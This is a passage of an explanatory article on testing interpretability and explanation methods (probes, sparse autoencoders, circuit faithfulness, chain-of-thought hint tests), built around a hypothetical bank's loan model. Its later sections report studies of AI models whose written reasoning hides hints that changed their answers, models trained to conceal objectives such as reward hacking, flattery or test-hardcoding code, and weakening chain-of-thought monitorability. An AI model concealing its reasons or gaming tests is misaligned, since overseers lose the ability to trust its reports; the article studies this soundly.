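| Deletion, comprehensiveness | The output depends on the highest-ranked inputs, for this model and baseline | Other inputs can stand in for the deleted ones, or the baseline equals the original value |
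| Sufficiency | The named inputs are enough to keep the output | The remaining input is too strange for the model to handle |
| Infidelity | The scores predict the size of the changes tested | The scores are in other units and only their order matters |
| Remove-and-retrain | The data contain no good substitute for the deleted inputs | The new model switched to a substitute |
| Randomised weights | The explanation isn't fixed by the input alone, though it may be noise | The model's output hardly changed either |
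| Overlap with a planted feature | The method found the feature in this model | The model relied on something else, or on part of the feature |

Comparing the attributions with random rankings makes a failed test more convincing. If the bank's attributions do no better than a shuffled list on the same applications, with two or three sensible baselines, the bank has little reason to keep them. Doing better than a shuffled list is only weak evidence that the attributions match the model, so the bank shouldn't advertise it.

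The bank's explanation has already failed a test that needs no formula, because changing an applicant's years in the job barely moved the estimate. The analysts should change years in the job and age together, to check whether the model gets the same information from age or another input. If the estimate still doesn't move, the letters are giving applicants the wrong reason, however well they score on other metrics.

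For less clear-cut results, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form on which researchers state what a metric is meant to measure, what evidence supports it and which property takes priority when metrics conflict. The bank should record its priority property and fix its baseline before it runs the tests. Otherwise, with this many metrics available, it could keep trying them until its letters passed one.

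## Testing claims about a model's internal workings

Even if the hypothetical bank corrects its letters, it won't know how its network gets from a postcode to an estimate. The analysts suspect that the network uses the postcode as a stand-in for wealth. That suspicion involves three claims, and each needs a different test. The first is that the network's internal activity contains information about how wealthy an area is. The second is that some part of that activity represents "wealthy area" rather than something that usually goes with it. The third is that some of the network's components use that part to raise or lower the estimate.

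Each of these tests needs a control, because a large network has so many parts that some will fit almost any description by chance.

### Probes and control tasks

When the network processes an application, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those numbers. The bank could record one layer's activations for 2,000 applicants, use official income figures to label each applicant's postcode as wealthy or not, and train the probe on half the applicants. Suppose the probe then classifies the postcode correctly for 90% of the other half.

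The bank can't yet conclude that the network has learned which areas are wealthy. The postcode is one of the network's inputs, so the activations differ from one postcode to the next, and the probe may have memorised which postcodes are wealthy. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. The analysts label each postcode by coin toss and train an identical probe on these random labels. Applicants from the same postcode share a label, so a probe that memorises postcodes can still do well. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the original probe and the control probe selectivity. If the control probe reaches 85%, selectivity is only 5 points, and memorising probably explains most of the original probe's success. If the control probe reaches 55%, selectivity is 35 points.

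A second control is a black-box baseline, the score someone could reach without looking inside the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways of detecting hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the activations of two language models. Its detection score is the probability that a text containing the concept gets a higher rating than a text without it, so guessing gives .50. Probes averaged .940, but a classifier that used only the word counts of each text reached .914. The probes' high score is therefore weak evidence about what the models represent.

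Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Wu and colleagues also tried to steer the models by adding each probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote an answer. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2, giving high scores only to those that expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Although the probes were excellent at recognising concepts, steering with them scored only .098, compared with .894 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

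Barez and colleagues report that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced many findings about what information models' activations contain. The bank can't learn from such findings whether wealth affects its decisions. To find out, the analysts would have to alter the wealth information inside the network and see whether the estimate changes.

### Scoring a description of a feature

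A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for these autoencoders, give the basic version. If *x* is the list of activations, the features *h* and the reconstruction *x̂* are

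*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ᵈ*h* + *b*ᵈ

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, which forces most of them to be zero for any given text. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should mean. A researcher who finds one that is active on passages about private schools, yachts and inheritance might call it "wealth".

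Karvonen and colleagues give a language model texts that activate a feature, and it generates a label describing the feature. They then give a language model the label and a new set of texts, and it predicts which ones activate the feature. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

That share depends heavily on the mix of active and inactive texts. The SAEBench set has 14 texts per feature, ten of them random and four chosen because they activate it. A random text rarely activates a given feature, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about ten times out of 14, or 71%. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 50 active and 50 inactive texts, which lowers that baseline to 50%. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured an average of .84 for a widely used autoencoder on the SAEBench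 version. That is 44% of the way from the 71% baseline to a perfect score, while a .90 on the balanced version is 80% of the way from its 50% baseline.

Scores also depend on which active texts are used, because a label based on a feature's strongest responses may not fit its weaker ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), descriptions scored significantly lower on randomly chosen fragments than on a mix that included the most active ones.

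Some features also fail to activate on inputs that a plausible label would cover. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that might be active on 95% of words beginning with S but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features activate on those words instead. A researcher who read only the active examples would label it "starts with S" and miss the exceptions.

### Descriptions of networks that have learned nothing

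Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by randomising a model's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to feature descriptions in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they gave the trained model new random numbers in place of each word, so that a repeated word had a different input each time. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and used it to judge whether the marked words in a text had activated the feature.

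In the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model, and only the control fell to about the level of guessing. In small models, random copies scored lower than trained ones, so the score distinguished them better.

The features of the random networks probably scored well because they were simple. They tended to respond to one or a few words, and a description such as "the word 'river'" is true and easy to apply. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but this didn't happen in the random copies. The description score measures how easy a feature is to describe, whether or not the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting a random baseline every time, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

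Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. Each feature has a direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In one version, they gave every feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reconstructed | .85 | .79 |
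| Description score | .90 | .87 |
| Identifying a known concept from one feature | .72 | .69 |
| Changing one fact, such as Paris's country, but not others | .72 | .73 |

This baseline is less random than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least .8 with its starting point, but a direction at that limit can still have a learned component of √(1 − .8²) = .6 of its length. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to .58. When they instead fixed the weights that determine which texts activate each feature, only about 30% of the features had description scores above .7. Training therefore has some effect, but the usual scores barely differ between full and heavily restricted training.

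The researchers' own impressions were no more reliable. They read the texts associated with the restricted autoencoders' best-scoring features and found that many of these features seemed to represent abstract concepts, including "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Anyone who saw only those examples would probably have concluded that the autoencoder had discovered how the model represents kindness.

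Researchers can check directly whether an autoencoder finds the right features by training it on artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

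### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple methods

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Those that reconstructed activations better did not reliably score better on the other measures. One type, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other types but was much better at keeping separate concepts apart. Simpler methods outperformed the autoencoders on several tasks, but individual autoencoder features identified known concepts better than the model's individual raw activations did.

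Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, later audited six of its measures. Scores on two that test how well features separate concepts could get worse during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both. On the other measures, rankings of very different autoencoders were mostly consistent, but rankings of similar ones were almost unrelated (average correlation .08). A small improvement on one of these measures may be only noise.

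AxBench's results are most useful to someone who already has a concept in mind. The simplest method in AxBench is difference in means, which takes the average activation for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it.

| Method | Detecting the concept (0 to 1) | Steering the model (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | .942 | .239 |
| Probe | .940 | .098 |
| Prompting a language model | .929 | .894 |
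| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | .917 | .157 |
| Counting words | .914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | .695 | .165 |

The method in the last row performs poorly, even though it takes far more computing than the method in the first. This is partly because the feature descriptions are poor. Using labelled texts instead of descriptions to choose a feature raised detection from .695 to .917, so good features often existed but were badly described. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions lean towards particular words and miss abstract concepts.

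Better selection did not improve steering in that experiment, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got a different result with their own method of selecting and labelling features. Their features steered almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that scored .615 in the original study. This contradicts the claim that the features can't control a model. However, the new method needs labelled examples, so it lacks the autoencoder's main advantage, which is finding concepts without them.

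The bank's analysts already suspect that the model uses wealth, so they should start with difference in means. An autoencoder would make more sense if they had no particular concept in mind and wanted a list of candidates, each of which they would then have to test.

### Faithfulness of a circuit

The third claim is that a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections, carries out a particular behaviour. In a well-known example, the small language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers measure this behaviour by how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" as the next word.

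To test a proposed circuit, they leave it running and replace the activity everywhere else. The replacement can be activity recorded on another prompt, an average over many prompts, or zeros. If the circuit does the job, the preference for "Mary" should survive. The usual score is

faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full-model score − corrupted score)

The corrupted score is the preference that remains when the researchers replace the circuit's activity too. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4.0, the corrupted model by 0.5 and the circuit by 3.3. Then

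(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = .80

The circuit preserves 80% of the preference that the replacement would otherwise remove. It doesn't necessarily contain 80% of the mechanism or give the right name 80% of the time. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that favour "John". Its preference for "Mary" might then be 4.35, which gives a faithfulness of 1.10. An average of .80 could come from half the prompts scoring 1.40 and the other half .20.

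Karvonen and colleagues use the same fraction to evaluate autoencoders. They replace the original activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. If the model's error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when zeros replace the activity, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0) = .95 of the performance.

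### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, because a "circuit" containing the whole network scores 1. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced the GPT-2 circuit in 2022, therefore added two more criteria.

A circuit is complete if removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model always has the same effect. Suppose components *a* and *b* can each produce the right answer alone. A circuit with only *a* is perfectly faithful, but when researchers remove *a* from both, the circuit fails while the full model still produces the right answer using *b*. The circuit is incomplete because it leaves out this backup, which would matter to anyone trying to switch the behaviour off.

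A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its components affects the answer, either while the others are all present or after some of them have been removed. Suppose someone proposes a circuit of *a*, *b* and *c*, where removing *c* never changes the answer. This circuit is complete but not minimal, because it includes *c*. Component *b* belongs in the circuit because removing it destroys the answer once *a* is gone, even though removing it changes nothing while *a* is present. Researchers can rarely check every combination, because a circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets.

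### A pass mark for a mechanism

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) turns this kind of test into pass/fail rules. The models in the study translated questions into database queries. A question might ask for a "url" when the database column was called "website", so a model had to read the table's description to find the right name. The researchers trained two identical small models, one with the descriptions and one without.

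A model passed on an example if it met three conditions. Changing the column name in the description had to shift the model's preference between the right and wrong names by more than a set amount. Restoring the original activity at a single layer had to reverse at least 90% of that shift. The layer that most often achieved this across all examples also had to achieve it on this one.

The model trained with descriptions passed on 76 of 100 examples, and the model trained without them still passed on 59. Without that comparison, a pass rate of 59% might have looked like decent evidence of a mechanism.

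Habibi and colleagues argue that their rules reveal what ordinary accuracy misses, since the second model got 93.5% of table and column names right without any description. But they also report a harder black-box test, in which both models received descriptions and had to get the whole query right. The first model scored 94.0% and the second 10.4%, a far clearer separation than the rules gave. Examining a model's internals could still show which layer is responsible for its behavior, which no accuracy score can show.

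### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can't tell whether a method has found the right circuit in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows the right circuit. One solution is to build models whose workings are known. Tracr, published in 2023, compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers can then tell when a method finds the wrong components. But compiled weights may look nothing like trained ones, so a method could succeed on them and fail on a real model. InterpBench, from 2024, partly addresses this problem with more realistic, semi-synthetic models that carry out specified circuits.

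*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares methods over four tasks and five models. One part of the benchmark covers circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which entrants submitted circuits of several sizes and were scored on the area under the faithfulness curve, so a method couldn't win with one enormous circuit. Combining several methods worked well, as did discarding components whose effects were unstable.

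In the other part, entrants try to find where a model stores a particular variable. They name a location and a way of reading it, and the organisers change the variable there to see whether the output changes as it should. Mueller and colleagues found that a method trained on labelled examples did best and that autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. This agrees with the AxBench results. However, other researchers had found faults in the labels or training of the autoencoders used in both studies, and neither study rules out that better autoencoders would do better.

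### When the standard score prefers the worse circuit

The circuit part of MIB, like most work on circuits, assumes that a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), using 14 tasks. Four came from language models in which earlier researchers had identified circuits, and ten came from InterpBench.

For each task, they compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then used 100 other prompts to measure behaviour, which for most tasks meant how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit rated more faithful did worse on the behaviour measure.

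The researchers first made circuits by swapping components in and out of the known ones, so no search method could be to blame. Using activity from other prompts as the replacement, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of these pairs in the four language-model tasks. They then compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found for the same tasks:

| Search method | How it finds connections | Pairs misranked | Average loss of agreement |
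|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | Adds up gradients along a path | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | Removes connections and tests the result | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses in the last column are small. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three different replacements, which gives 300 answers, so a loss of one point is about three answers, and some of these circuits may have scored worse by chance. The measures also differ, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still change a few answers that were nearly tied.

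With other replacements, the errors were too large to be due to chance. When the researchers replaced activity outside the circuit with zeros, faithfulness misranked 42.9% of the Edge-SP pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher agreed with the model 11.75 points less often on average. A different formula would not have fixed this. Across all the circuits from search methods in the language-model tasks, three versions of faithfulness all ranked the wrong circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, though the difference in agreement with the model was five points or more in only 144 of those.

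Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside the circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals changes the components' inputs, so they compute something they might never compute in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replacement signals, not because the model uses it.

To test this explanation, the researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of replaced signals was enough. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the 96 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Running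 the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoring signals can reverse any ranking.

The study gives a reason to distrust circuits that researchers have found by hand. The published circuit for one task, completing the documentation of a computer program, gave the full model's answer only 34% of the time, and three of the four search methods did better on average. But the study doesn't establish which circuits are correct. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can give the model's answers by a different route, and their measure of behaviour also replaces activity outside the circuit.

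For the bank, a circuit with a faithfulness of .80 would be worth reporting only alongside its size, the type of replacement used and how often its decisions match the full model's. If the preferred circuit changes when the analysts use activity from other applicants as the replacement instead of zeros, they haven't yet found a circuit they can rely on.

### Falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability

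These failures have led some researchers to ask for general standards. In the May 2026 position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that looking inside a model could become a form of evaluation if the resulting claims met three conditions. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the same interpretation holds in repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can say where the model will fail before it does.

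They rate four families of methods against these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide from concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each word | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None gets three "yes" ratings, but the ratings are the researchers' judgement, and the researchers give no rule for telling a "maybe" from a "yes". The "yes" for probes is generous, because a probe's result depends heavily on its control.

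Their central example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose a neuron causes this, and every doctor in the training data is male. The neuron could mean "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it may not be. Both readings fit all the data, so telling them apart requires new cases, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

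A feature's apparent meaning can fail to hold for a different kind of text. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a feature that seemed to control a model's refusals. Researchers had identified the feature from chat-style conversations, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

Barez and colleagues cite the argument as a sign that the field's standards are still evolving, but their support is hardly independent, since Fazl Barez is an author of both papers. On the other side, Karvonen and colleagues warn in the earlier SAEBench paper that numerical measures may miss insights that researchers get from examining features by hand. That is a good reason to keep examining features, which can suggest hypotheses, but researchers still need to test those hypotheses, especially since features from a heavily restricted autoencoder can look just as meaningful.

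The bank's claim about wealth could meet all three conditions if the analysts wrote down a prediction first. Wealthy areas in the bank's home city might also be nearest its branches, so a "wealth" direction could represent distance instead. The analysts could predict that moving refused applicants' activations along that direction will raise their estimates by at least five points. They could also predict that this will hold in wealthy areas far from any branch, and that a move of the same size in a random direction will have less effect. If the prediction fails on applicants they haven't used before, they should drop the claim.

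## Testing explanations against a language model's behaviour

Testing a circuit or a feature requires access to a model's activations. A language model can also explain its own answers in writing, and anyone who can send it questions can test those explanations. Suppose the hypothetical bank tries out a language model that reads loan applications, recommends a decision and writes its reasons. The reasons are fluent and specific, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, so they may not match what determined the recommendation.

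Researchers can change part of a question put to a language model and check whether the explanation accounts for any change in the answer. They can also train a model to follow a rule they choose, then check whether its explanations reveal the rule or an outside investigator can find it.

### Inserting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, a faithful account should mention the hint. The score is

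faithfulness rate = switches where the account mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose the bank takes 200 applications that the model recommends approving and adds to each the note "The branch manager expects this one to be refused."

| | Reasons mention the note | Reasons don't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to refusal | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Still approved | 50 | 90 | 140 |
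| Total | 65 | 135 | 200 |

The faithfulness rate is 15/60 = 25%. The 140 applications in the second row don't count, because a note that had no effect doesn't need to appear in the reasons.

Some of the 60 switches may have nothing to do with the manager, since any change to the prompt can change a language model's answer. If a neutral note, such as "This application arrived on a Tuesday", turns 12 of the approvals into refusals, about 12 of the 60 switches would probably have happened anyway. If none of the explanations for those 12 mentioned the manager, the rate for the other 48 is 15/48 = 31%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem with open-ended questions, where a random switch is unlikely to match the hinted answer. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so the bank needs the neutral note.

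Miles Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023. They added biases to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and looked at the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. The biases changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention the biases.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when hints had changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

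### How the hint and the judge affect the rate

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Model size explained little of the difference.

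Young scored the same responses in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach the answer. The second searched for key phrases, such as an expert's opinion, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If there was no match, a panel of three other language models judged the response.

| Hint | Claude's judgement | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
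| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With the professor hint, reasoning that mentions the professor but claims to reach the same answer independently would pass the phrase search, though Claude might reject it. Across all the switches, the second method gave 82.6%, compared with 69.7% from Claude's judgements. The second method also ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while Claude's judgements ranked it seventh. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so the results don't show which is more accurate.

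DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness with Claude as the judge, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient and the model may have changed. A vendor that tells the bank its model is "75% faithful" should therefore specify which hints and which judge were used.

The bank also has to decide whether to test the chain of thought or the final answer. In a rougher, keyword-only analysis, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the prompt only told them to select an answer, so short replies without reasons would produce the same gap. If loan officers see only the final answer, the bank should ask the model to include its reasons there and test those reasons.

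### Changing the input or the explanation

Hint tests cover only causes that researchers insert, and they need models that follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models follow hints less often as they improve, leaving too few changed answers to score. If a hint changes only five answers out of 500, each of those five moves the faithfulness rate by 20 percentage points. The models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer often, in 20% to 45% of cases on average, but this may be partly because the hints were blunt.

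Another option is to ask the model what would change its answer. Suppose the bank's model gives the explanation that it would have approved an applicant with £5,000 less debt. The bank can test this by resubmitting the application with that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores such explanations by how often the model's own edit changes its answer. Each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of 12 percentage points in this rate. A model could pass by rewriting the entire application, so the study also measures how close each edit stays to the original. Even a small edit that works shows only one way to change the decision, and it may not identify the main reason for it.

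Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the explanation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts a test with three steps. The model answers a question given its own explanation, edits the explanation to support a different answer, and then answers the question again in a new session, given the edited version. If its answer changes to match the edited explanation, the original counts as faithful.

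That standard is too generous, because a model whose output follows any text in its prompt would pass with any explanation, including one unrelated to the answer it originally gave. The test shows that an explanation in the prompt can influence the model, but not that the explanation describes how the model produced its original answer.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mayne and colleagues avoid hints by testing whether an explanation helps another model predict what the first one will do. The predictor sees a question, the first model's answer and a similar question. It predicts the answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculate what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

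normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 80% correct without explanations and 85% correct with them, the normalised gain is .05/.20 = 25%.

The researchers built 7,000 pairs of questions from existing data on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the data sets, the two questions described real cases that differed in at most two features, which avoided unnatural edits. The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and averaged the results over five predictors.

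Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Perfect prediction was impossible because a model can answer the same question differently at different times. For one model with a gain of 35.6%, the researchers estimated that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

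An explanation could also help because it is sensible, even if it doesn't describe the model's own reasoning. To check for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
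| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage was consistent but only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. An outside model provided about nine-tenths of the benefit without access to the reasoning it was supposed to explain. A high normalised gain is therefore not proof that the bank's model can report its own reasons.

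Explanations can also be good on average while some are very bad. Among the models with individually reported results, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

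The predictors in these tests were language models, and people may gain less from the explanations. The questions also gave the models being explained no obvious reason to misreport how they decided, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold if those models had such a reason.

Written reasoning may also become less reliable evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from testing at the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

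### Training a model to have a secret

In all these tests, researchers know what they changed in the question but not how the model decides. To have a known answer to check findings against, they can train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask investigators who don't know about it to find it.

In one such exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. A team also can't repeat the exercise once it knows the objective.

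Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 models to examine. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, opposing AI regulation or praising only researchers from Anthropic. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

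The investigator could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checked whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Automatically varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
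| Automatically varied prompts for the model to write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Automatically varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. They use a second language model to generate many varied prompts and run them all. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Much of their success therefore came from the automation.

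Some internal tools helped with particular models. The investigator detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with features from a sparse autoencoder. But the investigator succeeded 15 times on the same model with automatically varied openings.

The investigator can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One hidden behaviour was to write programs that contained the expected test results instead of solving the problem. An autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, which was a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, a tool distracted the investigator. When researchers changed a model's activations to encourage honesty, its answers often described faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

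The success rate does not penalise wrong guesses, and every model has a planted behaviour. An auditor using this design should add some models without one and count how often the investigator wrongly reports a planted behaviour. Comparing the same ten guesses with behaviours from other models would show how often guesses match by chance.

### Pando: models with a known decision rule

AuditBench tests whether an investigator can name a behaviour, but a bank may need to know exactly which inputs determine a decision. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with decision trees. The yes-or-no decisions were whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. Each case had ten labelled facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower. The researchers generated random trees that each used one to four of those facts, and trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model,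 to follow each tree. They kept only models that made the right decision more than 95% of the time.

The researchers also controlled what the models said about themselves:

- Some learned only the decisions, with no explanations.
- Some learned to give faithful explanations, which stated the facts that the tree used.
- Some learned to give confident but unfaithful explanations, based on a different rule that shared no facts with the real one.

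The bank's refusal letters resemble the unfaithful group's explanations, because they cite years in the job while the network's decisions depend on the postcode. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of decision type, number of facts and explanation group, for a total of 720 (3 × 4 × 3 × 20).

For each model, an investigator received ten random cases with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 used them to work out a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. Accuracy was the percentage of decisions predicted correctly. In the other conditions, the investigator received the same ten cases plus the results of one additional method. The table shows the accuracy without any additional method, followed by each method's gain or loss in percentage points.

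| Added to the ten cases | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline accuracy) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | +1.4 | +8.8 | −1.9 |
| Relevance patching | +4.7 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
| Gradients | +2.9 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Logit lens | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Similarity to input words | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
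| Circuit tracing | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.5 |

Gradients and relevance patching both estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activity into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Each accuracy score has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way, so the small gains and losses may be noise.

Only the gradient-based methods helped in all three groups. Investigators who saw unfaithful explanations mentioned facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Accuracy fell only slightly, perhaps because the ten real decisions often contradicted the false explanation.

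### Why a black-box baseline is needed

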